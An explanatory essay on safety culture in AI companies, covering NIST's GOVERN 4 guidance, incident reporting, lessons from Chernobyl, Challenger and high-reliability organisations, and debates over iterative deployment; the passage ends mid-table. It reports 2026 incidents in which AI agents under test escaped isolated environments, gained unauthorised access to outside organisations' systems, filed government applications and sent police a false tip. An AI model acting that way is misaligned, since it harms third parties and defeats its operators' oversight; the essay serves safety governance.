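# Safety culture in AI development teams: documenting impacts, reporting incidents and sharing information

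## What AI teams are asked to do, and the terms used

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determines how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with speed or cost. In a company that builds AI systems, it affects whether an engineer objects to a launch date, whether anyone writes the objection down, who may stop a test that has gone wrong, and whom the company tells after a system has done harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, has set out in a few sentences what it thinks AI teams should do about safety culture. Those sentences are vague in places and leave most of the practical questions unanswered.

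### The NIST framework and GOVERN 4

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. Organisations may adopt as much or as little of it as suits them.

The *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of NIST's AI risk management framework (RMF), divides the work into four functions. MAP covers finding out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might affect. MEASURE covers testing and tracking. MANAGE covers acting on the results. GOVERN applies across the other three and covers the organisation's policies, lines of responsibility, training, dealings with suppliers and outsiders, and culture. NIST breaks each function into numbered categories and subcategories. It words each of these as an outcome and leaves the organisation to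 decide how to achieve it.

GOVERN 4 is the category on culture. NIST wants teams "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk", and it lists three subcategories under that line. (Elsewhere in the chapter NIST writes of "risk culture", the wider term in risk management for how people notice, discuss and act on any risk.)

In GOVERN 4.1, NIST asks for policies and practices that foster critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset", from design through to use, to minimise harmful effects. An outsider can't inspect a mindset directly but can check for the policies. NIST's companion *AI RMF Playbook* offers optional suggestions for what to put in them. According to the Playbook text reproduced on the third-party site myctrl.tools, the suggestions for GOVERN 4.1 include involving legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of the design process, arranging for people to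 challenge design and deployment decisions, and protecting whistleblowers. NIST leaves each organisation to determine its own risk tolerance, so two companies could both satisfy GOVERN 4.1 and make opposite decisions about the same launch.

Under GOVERN 4.2, teams should document the risks and potential impacts of the technology they "design, develop, deploy, evaluate, and use", and should communicate about the impacts "more broadly". The teams doing the work are responsible for this, so a compliance department cannot do all of it for them. The guidance applies to organisations that use a system they bought as well as those that build one. Teams usually produce an impact assessment, which is a structured record of whom a system may affect, how, how badly, and what the team will do about it. "More broadly" could mean to another department or to the general public, since no audience is specified.

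Under NIST's GOVERN 4.3 subcategory, an organisation should have practices that enable testing AI, identifying incidents and sharing information. An incident is roughly an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary set for it, though legal and official definitions differ. The subcategory does not set a deadline or specify who should receive the information.

This wording dates from 2023, and NIST is now rewriting the framework. NIST says in a notice at the top of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's core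 structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The NIST Playbook page still listed the update as in progress at the end of August 2026, and no revised text has appeared since. Version 1.0 of the voluntary framework therefore remains current. Under the numbering rules in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a minor revision would become version 1.1, and only a major one would change the first digit.

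GOVERN 4 may well survive the revision unchanged, since its wording mentions none of the subjects on the White House list. GOVERN 3 is very unlikely to, because it covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Losing it would also affect safety culture. NIST argues in the same chapter that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly and so have more chances to bring up problems, and GOVERN 4.1 depends on that behaviour.

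### The three subcategories as one loop

The subcategories depend on one another, although NIST warns that the framework's actions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered set of steps. People voice doubts about a plan, and someone turns a doubt into a written risk and a test. Tests, and later real use, reveal failures. Staff investigate the failures, and what they learn changes the next system and the doubts people think to raise about it. NIST includes this kind of feedback in MAP 5.1, which counts public incident reports among the evidence for estimating how likely and how large an impact will be.

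GOVERN 4 leaves out one step of this loop, investigation. NIST mentions identifying incidents and sharing information there, but leaves response to the MANAGE function. A company that followed only GOVERN 4 could identify an incident and announce it without finding out why it happened.

A hypothetical example shows how documenting impacts, reporting incidents and sharing information fit together. A company is building a system that reads insurance claims and rejects late ones. A tester says in a meeting that she is not sure it handles day-first dates correctly. Her manager asks her to write up the concern, and the team adds to its impact assessment that people with foreign paperwork may lose valid claims. An evaluation on 400 letters with day-first dates finds eleven wrong rejections. The engineers fix the fault and release the system. Two months later, a clerk notices a strange rejection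 of a letter dated using the Thai calendar, overturns it by hand and tells the company. The claimant lost nothing, so this is a near miss, an event that could readily have become an incident but did not. The investigators find that the company buys all its test letters from one domestic supplier, and that nobody was responsible for asking what the supplier left out. The company assigns someone that responsibility, widens the test set for its next product and shares the lesson with other firms in the industry.

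If the tester had kept quiet about the day-first fault, the company's first record of it would probably have been a customer's complaint. The company would have kept buying the same letters if the clerk had corrected the later rejection without telling anyone.

### Five terms from AI development

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta matter most for the events of 2026.

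Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, an AI agent can take actions. The fullest official definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act on its own in pursuit of a goal that somebody has specified. An agent typically consists of a generative model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools, and it may contain several sub-agents. The three agencies write "SI agents", for super intelligence, because a recent executive order directed US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, as ExecutiveGov's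 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The new term does not imply a finding that the systems exceed human ability.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. NIST wants organisations to test systems before deployment and regularly during operation, and to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. Evaluators can test a chatbot by reading its answers, but to test an agent they have to let it act, often inside a practice copy of a real environment. If the separation between the copy and the real environment fails, the test can do damage. Most of the 2026 incidents discussed in later sections happened this way.

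A red team attacks a system on purpose to find its weak points. In the Playbook text at myctrl.tools, red-team members are outside experts or staff who are independent of the people working on the system. Independence matters because people who have worked on a model for a long time have reason to hope it passes.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or acts on tendencies, that its developers did not intend. In misuse, by contrast, a person directs a system to do harm. Misalignment is hard to establish because the same act can come from a model's tendencies or from a badly built test. NIST, NSA and CISA avoid the question by defining a control incident by conduct alone, as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An agent that exploits a human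 configuration error can therefore cause a control incident, whatever its aims.

Anthropic's incidents show why this is convenient. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recounts that Anthropic mainly blamed its test software and its operations. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. People can disagree about how much misalignment was involved, but the organisational failure is clear.

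### Sharing, reporting and response

On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). One of the presenters was the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body founded by leading AI developers. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish three activities that people often treat as one.

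| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society | Formal notice to an authority that a qualifying event has occurred | Containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by the authority | Containment and repair |
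| Timing | Continuous, whether or not an incident has occurred | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Two-way or among many parties | One-way, typically from company to authority | Two-way or among many parties, mainly internal teams and the people affected |

The separation matters because a developer that finds a weakness in its model may want to warn its rivals the same day, on incomplete evidence, but will hesitate if the warning might count as a formal admission to a regulator. FMF therefore advised against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. It also advised against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

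The forum has a stake in this because it runs sharing channels for frontier developers and takes no part in mandatory reporting. Companies like those that founded it would also have to meet the deadlines, so its call for longer ones deserves somewhat less weight. Its point about response still holds, because filing a report with a regulator does not stop a running agent.

Official usage groups these activities differently. NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident management into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report). The last stage covers coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. Under the forum's scheme, dealing with affected parties belongs to response, and much of the public disclosure would count as sharing. Some cases fit neither scheme neatly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026)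 notes that the agencies' guidance also provides channels for telling them about near misses. A company that uses these channels is addressing an authority, as in reporting, but it does so voluntarily and without an incident, as in sharing. A company's statement that it "reported" an event may therefore not make clear whom it told or under what obligation.

### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

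Between July and October 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had acted outside their limits on other people's systems. OpenAI was the first, disclosing on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI-hosting firm Hugging Face. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), encouraged other laboratories to perform similar reviews. More disclosures followed in October. One Anthropic model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, Hoefer writes,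 and another had sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic described the cases it disclosed that month as having "minimal real-world impact". The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta over the four months, about half of which reached an outside party. His estimate of more than 80 is less reliable, since he does not list the cases and his company sells security services. On 9 October the White House said that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, and a week later NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices.

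## What a safety culture is and whether a company can build one

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it to describe what the plant and the wider Soviet nuclear industry had lacked. INSAG-4, a report the group published in 1991, defined it as roughly the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues the attention they warrant ahead of any other goal.

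The definition covers organisations because the actions of the people in the control room explain only part of the Chernobyl accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, traces the causes back to the Politburo. Soviet leaders wanted nuclear plants sooner, and the industry ignored design flaws to keep up. Before the accident, the authorities delayed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The delay created a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognise.

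### Reason's parts and just culture

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draws its idea of safety culture from the psychologist James Reason, according to the National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024). In 1997 Reason described an "informed" culture, in which the people running a dangerous operation know what condition it is in. He thought this depended on four things. Staff report errors and near misses (a reporting culture). They trust the organisation to treat them fairly when they do (a just culture). The organisation can change how it works when its procedures cause errors (a flexible culture), and it draws the right conclusions from what it hears (a learning culture). If one part is missing, the others soon stop working. People who see a colleague lose her job over an honest report will stop reporting, and so will people whose reports never change anything.

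Just culture, the part of a safety culture that outsiders most often mistake for leniency, lets people report honest mistakes without punishment but still has consequences for reckless conduct. James Reason suggested telling the two apart by asking whether another competent person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. Suppose an engineer connects a test machine to the live internet because two setup guides contradict each other. Most of her colleagues would have made the same mistake, and punishing her would not fix the guides for the next person. An engineer who knows what a monitor is for but switches it off because its alarms are slowing him down fails the test.

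Blame is harder to assign when everyone on a team switches off a safety monitor and the manager knows. Somebody has to decide whether the cause is individual recklessness or the company's way of working, and the company has an interest in the answer. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman with a bicycle. The automated system failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use the case to illustrate what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the larger system. A just culture therefore needs someone to judge the managers' part as well as the operator's.

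### Compliance, climate and risk culture

An organisation can comply with the rules that apply to it and still be unsafe. The Chernobyl operators insisted to investigators that they had faithfully followed procedures. Kroll and colleagues also describe how Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8 airliner. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed. A safety culture would have led people to ask whether the tanker was the right comparison, not just whether the evidence would satisfy the regulator.

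Safety climate is what employees say about safety in surveys. The National Academies warn that a survey captures only the surface of a culture at one moment. This limitation also matters when outsiders try to rate AI companies.

NIST's broader term, risk culture, also covers the risk of losing money, and a healthy risk culture may lead a company to take more risk. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 was a failure of risk culture that involved no physical danger. The bank's own stress test had shown that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds. Kroll and colleagues recount that its risk department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Safety is narrower because it aims to prevent certain defined losses altogether, whereas risk management sets a level of loss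 that the organisation can accept.

The psychologist Edgar Schein's account of culture helps explain why an organisation's practices may not match its beliefs. He distinguished visible artefacts, stated values and the shared assumptions that people no longer notice. In an AI company, a launch checklist is an artefact and a published promise to put safety first is a stated value. The belief that engineers can always patch a problem after launch would be an assumption. According to the National Academies, artefacts are the easiest of these to change and assumptions the hardest. Reason's scheme deals mainly with what an organisation has and does, which makes it more useful to a manager but also easier to imitate.

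### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised this work on "high-reliability organisations" as five habits in their book *Managing the Unexpected*.

The best known principle is preoccupation with failure. Staff treat an anomaly or a near miss as information about the state of the system, even when it caused no harm. Reluctance to simplify means distrusting convenient labels. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA staff classed the damage to its heat shield as a familiar maintenance problem, which made it look less urgent than it was. Sensitivity to operations means that managers watch what is happening on the deck or in the control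 room rather than relying on the plan. Commitment to resilience means assuming that some failures will get through and preparing in advance to contain them. Deference to expertise means that in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

For AI developers, the most relevant finding is that these organisations could perform well with unreliable equipment, since AI models are also unreliable and nobody expects to perfect one soon. According to Kroll and colleagues, the organisations manage known weaknesses by having people check one another's work, valuing maintenance as well as invention, and spreading responsibility for safety widely while keeping it clear who decides.

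SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme for certifying submarine hulls, has one of the most impressive safety records. The Navy created it in 1963 after losing the USS Thresher. In *Reflections on safety*, an essay on what AI developers can learn from spaceflight, a former spacecraft test engineer writes that no certified submarine has sunk since. The USS Scorpion sank in 1968, but *Reflections on safety* treats it as uncertified because of schedule pressure. Kroll and colleagues count it as covered by the programme, but say that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea. Both sources blame schedule pressure. If the Scorpion was outside the programme, SUBSAFE's perfect record excludes a submarine that the Navy did not certify because it was in a hurry.

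### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

NASA launched the shuttle Challenger on a freezing morning in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had recommended a postponement because they worried about how the unprecedented cold would affect the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters. NASA managers challenged the recommendation until Thiokol's managers approved the launch. The cold made the seals too stiff to hold back the hot exhaust, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

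Pressure to keep to the schedule explains why managers wanted to launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why the danger had come to look acceptable. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for, but the shuttle returned safely each time. Staff concluded that this amount of damage was tolerable, and they compared the next case with the last one they had accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance: people gradually accept departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The NASA staff she studied largely followed their procedures, which gave them a way to approve each step.

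The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle's earlier record of 24 flights without a loss was too short to show which estimate was right, because even at the engineers' rate, 24 safe flights in a row had a probability of about 79 per cent (0.99 to the power of 24). Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

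An AI company could drift in the same way. Anthropic said the cases it disclosed in October 2026 did little damage, but the early O-ring erosion did not harm the missions either. The risk is that a company will compare the next escape with the last one that turned out fine, instead of judging it by the rule that agents stay inside their limits.

### Perrow's objection

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to doubt that good habits can be enough. A dangerous technology is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled when one step follows another so quickly, with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such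 accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

He also thought that managers of such systems face contradictory demands. People on the spot need freedom to improvise because the systems are complex, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled obedience. Researchers on high reliability reply that aircraft carrier crews manage both, by following a strict hierarchy in routine work and deferring to expertise when something goes wrong.

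It is hard to tell from the record which of them is right. Researchers selected high-reliability organisations for their low accident rates, so luck or generous budgets may explain some of what they found. A long period without accidents also does not prove that a system is safe. Kroll and colleagues agree with the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose position is between the two. She thinks an added control can reduce risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Controls added piecemeal after each scare tend to stop matching the real system over time. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

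Ordinary software already behaves as Perrow described. In 2024 a faulty update to a widely used security product stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. AI agents that act faster than people can read their logs are even more tightly coupled. If Perrow is right, a developer should spend less on additional monitors and more on slack: slower agents, fewer connections between systems, and test machines with no physical route to the internet.

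### The case for importing these practices into AI

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, argued in *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations* (2018) that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. He was writing mainly about organisations that use AI. David Manheim, in the preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, argues for a safety culture across the whole AI industry. He says that audits and standards turn into box-ticking unless people care about safety.

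1. Some failures of advanced AI would be so harmful that developers must make them very rare.
2. Better models will not achieve this alone, because accidents come from people, organisations and machines acting together.
3. Some organisations have run dangerous technologies for decades with few accidents, and their habits explain a good part of the record.
4. The same habits would work in a company that develops AI.
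5. Such a company can adopt them deliberately and keep them while it competes.

The incidents of 2026 strongly support the claim that organisations matter. A better model would not have corrected the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test machines online. Perrow's objection weakens the claim about habits but does not refute it. Most of the difficulty is in getting a different kind of company to adopt the habits.

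Checklists work when people know what to check. A pilot confirms the position of the flaps because earlier crews forgot to. Manheim concedes that most AI risks do not fit such routines, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a new model can misbehave. But many of the failures in 2026 were familiar ones involving network connections and unclear instructions, and a checklist might have caught those. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is exceptional, because complicated software has always surprised its makers. That seems right about the environment around a model but too confident about the model itself, because nobody can yet predict its tendencies from a specification. Importing routines that do not fit also does harm, because staff learn to skip the pointless ones and get into the habit of skipping checks.

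AI companies also change their product much faster than a power station changes its reactor. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models in at most three and a half years. Crews on a carrier learn by repeating the same operation, and a company that launches a model every few months can develop good launch routines the same way. But it has less time between launches to learn from what went wrong. Kroll and colleagues write that when work runs late, the lost time often comes out of the safety margin.

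Commercial rivalry is a more serious obstacle. The US Navy, unlike a company, doesn't lose customers when it keeps a submarine in dock. Companies can still compete and be safe. Airlines rarely crash, and the aluminium company Alcoa achieved a remarkable record of both safety and profit under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000. The National Academies quote his view that safety "should never be a priority. It should be a prerequisite". But O'Neill was protecting his own workforce, and an airline loses passengers when one of its planes crashes, whereas most of the harm falls on outsiders when an AI agent breaks into somebody else's network. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a company can commit itself to safety where that serves its long-term interest, but that otherwise regulation or other outside pressure has to bind it. Whether an AI company can keep these habits while competing therefore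 depends on what its rivals are required to do.

Finally, aviation and nuclear power have long accident records, and most of their rules are responses to particular disasters. AI has had about one summer of serious agent incidents. These are valuable because they did limited damage and investigators could find their causes. But they are weak evidence of how often a much worse failure would occur, just as 24 safe flights were weak evidence of the shuttle's risk.

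So the case holds for keeping agents contained, reporting faults, and giving people time and authority to stop, which together make up a large part of the work. It is much weaker for predicting what a new model will do.

### What a manager can change

Companies that accept the argument tend to look for something to install. Kroll and colleagues warn against this, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, who noticed that engineers treat culture like an operating system. A safety culture grows out of how people in an organisation deal with one another, including who has power over whom, and a manager who copies its elements from elsewhere cannot predict their effects. A company can appoint an official critic, write documentation and hold exercises without changing what it launches. Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch at a meeting beforehand, and it went ahead anyway.

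In that case, there was no commitment that the objection would count. Kroll and colleagues say that culture can permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one. Whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a small loss to avoid a larger one later. If it hasn't, people argue the question again each time, usually with a deadline approaching.

A manager can make that decision in advance, and software companies already have a method for it. Site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running, uses an "error budget". A service that aims to be available 99.9 per cent of the time, for example, has a budget of about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Developers may launch new features only while some of those minutes remain. Senior managers can usually override the rule, but the practice deliberately makes this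 difficult, and they must later write up what happened. The discipline's standard textbook claims that the budget removes politics from the negotiation. Kroll and colleagues think it moves the politics to an earlier and more formal stage, which is still an improvement.

The method needs some adaptation because an error budget allows a certain amount of failure, which is unacceptable when the harm is irreversible. An AI company could instead count precursors to such harm, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and set the budget at or close to zero.

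Managers also decide what gets rewarded. Kroll and colleagues argue that old failures reappear in AI companies in several ways, including through targets that favour releases and growth and through safety reviewers who have no veto. A manager can change both within a quarter. The evidence Kroll and colleagues offer is limited, since it consists mostly of historical cases that ended badly, and they acknowledge that researchers have hardly begun to test which governance practices make AI systems safer. But waiting for such tests would mean keeping the existing incentives, which have no better evidence behind them.

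### Robinson's resignation and iterative deployment

In early October 2026, David Robinson published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic*. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its preparedness framework, the company's policy for judging and managing dangerous capabilities, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

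Robinson criticises "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He argues that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more powerful, as the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 reports in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. He sees an assumption of the kind Schein described behind the method. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him on an "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

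David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wants laboratories to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports" (quoted in People Matters), with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In a WBOI interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, but whose error is caught by other safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. He asks companies to draw on that expertise, and to develop new science for ensuring that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before they build anything significantly more capable.

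Robinson is only one witness, and people who write resignation essays are usually unhappy with their employer. But he ran the safety reports, so he was well placed to see how much care went into each launch. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2025) reported. Robinson says he should have stayed and fought for change, but the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

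OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint reports that it is also working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The reply deserves some credit, because pausing can put a company behind its competitors, but it answers only part of the criticism. Robinson complains that OpenAI acts after something has gone wrong, and that would still be true if the company paused after every failure.

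The best argument for staged release is that it lets developers and society learn as AI improves. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI's version of this argument. If powerful AI arrived in a single jump, developers could only rehearse for that moment and treat every weaker system with exaggerated caution. If it arrives gradually, each system teaches them how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. The history of the industries Robinson admires supports this. Airlines and nuclear operators learned good procedures from accidents, many of them fatal, rather than working them out in advance. A developer that meets its failures early, while they are small, may learn the same lessons with less harm.

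A company can release a model in stages and still be careful. OpenAI has presented its handling of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it at first held back, as an example of the older, overcautious approach. Miles Brundage, who worked on that release, disagrees. In a reply reported by Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which he considers entirely consistent with iterative deployment.

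The argument holds only if each failure is small enough to recover from and visible enough to study, the company finishes learning from it before the next step, and the next system resembles the current one. Robinson accepts that the approach worked well for chatbots. He thinks that agents able to act on their own have broken the first condition, or soon will, and that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown. He and OpenAI mainly disagree about whether failures will remain recoverable, which OpenAI's case depends on. Every failure OpenAI has disclosed so far has been recoverable, but this offers only limited reassurance, because the shuttle's early flights also returned safely before Challenger was lost.

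The comparison with nuclear power also has a weakness. Leveson's review of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, as summarised by the National Academies, lists complacency among the Japanese regulator's failings and attributes it partly to reliance on redundancy. Extra barriers protect a laboratory only if a single mistake cannot disable several of them at once.

Staged release also does little about escapes during testing, which dominated the incidents of 2026. Limiting a launch to a few customers doesn't contain a model that has already escaped from a test machine onto the internet. OpenAI's promise of earlier monitoring does address this, and so would Robinson's redundancy, provided somebody has the authority to act on an alert.

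## How teams challenge plans and raise concerns

The Thiokol engineers had the right expertise and a meeting to speak in, but no power to change the decision about Challenger. Risk managers call what was missing "effective challenge", which NIST's Playbook entry for GOVERN 4.1 describes as the questioning of important decisions by experts with "the authority and stature" to change them. The entry's reading list includes the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the mathematical models that banks rely on, which made the phrase standard in banking. Under that guidance, effective challenge depends on challengers having an incentive to find faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to get them fixed.

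### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that manages customers' cloud computing accounts, including renting and paying for machines. The team leader asks everyone to imagine that it is six months after the launch, which was a disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons. One engineer writes that the agent rented thousands of machines overnight and a customer got the bill. The team members take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have read them all, and then change the plan to deal with the worst problems.

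A pre-mortem brings out worries that people have kept to themselves. Predicting failure can look disloyal, but in this exercise the leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. Pre-mortems could help AI developers look for risks they haven't yet identified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A pre-mortem won't reveal a danger that nobody in the room can imagine, so it helps to invite people from outside the team.

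Pre-mortems are popular, but the evidence for them is limited. In his article, Klein claims that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it. The claim rests on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people came up with more reasons when they treated an outcome as certain. The experiment did not test whether those reasons were correct. In 2010 Klein and two colleagues asked 178 people to judge a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and a pre-mortem lowered their confidence in it more than ordinary criticism did. That is useful for an overconfident team, but neither study followed real projects to see whether those that used pre-mortems failed less often.

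If the team holds the exercise after the company has announced a launch date, people tend to write down only the problems they can fix before that date.

### Assigned challengers

Some teams appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. This helps the team catch assumptions that everyone shares, and it spares the critic the disapproval that can come with volunteering objections. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with theirs.

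Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than someone playing devil's advocate. Her experiments also suggested that role-play can backfire, because people who have listened to a devil's advocate may think up new arguments for what they already believed.

The role of devil's advocate can even neutralise a real dissenter. George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War in the 1960s. His colleagues made him the government's devil's advocate, and the escalation continued. James Thomson, a former White House aide, wrote in 1968 that Ball felt good about having spoken and the others felt good about having listened.

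A company can reduce this risk by choosing someone with real doubts and by requiring the plan's owner to answer the objections in writing before the decision. It can also have the challenger do red-teaming, which NIST lists among the mechanisms for effective challenge. A red team can demonstrate a failure that a devil's advocate could only predict.

### Independent review boards

Universities and hospitals generally need approval from a review board before they run experiments on people. The board's members have no part in the project, so they are better able to notice harm to people who aren't involved in planning it, and they have less to lose if it stops. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the research on American boards and found plenty of evidence that boards treat similar studies differently, but little on whether they protect participants.

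A company's ethics board may also lack the power of a hospital's. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of outside experts. In spring 2022 the members voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop the drones anyway. The board had correctly identified a plan that would cause an outcry, but Axon paused the project only after nine members, a majority, had resigned.

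OpenAI chose a stronger arrangement in September 2024, when it gave a committee of its directors authority to delay a model release over safety concerns. Such a committee still depends on staff for information. If, a few days before launch, it sees only the product team's summary, it will usually approve the release.

### A launch decision through three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated firms combine several checks in a structure called the three lines of defence. The builders are responsible for the risks of what they build. A separate risk function sets limits and checks the builders' claims. Internal audit examines whether both are doing their jobs, and reports to the board. NIST suggests the structure as one way to promote effective challenge, but says it may be impractical for smaller organisations.

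At the invented cloud company, the powers might look like this:

| Who | May object to | May delay the launch? | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any engineer or risk analyst | Anything in the plan | No | Nothing alone |
| Product lead (builders) | Anything in the plan | Yes | The design |
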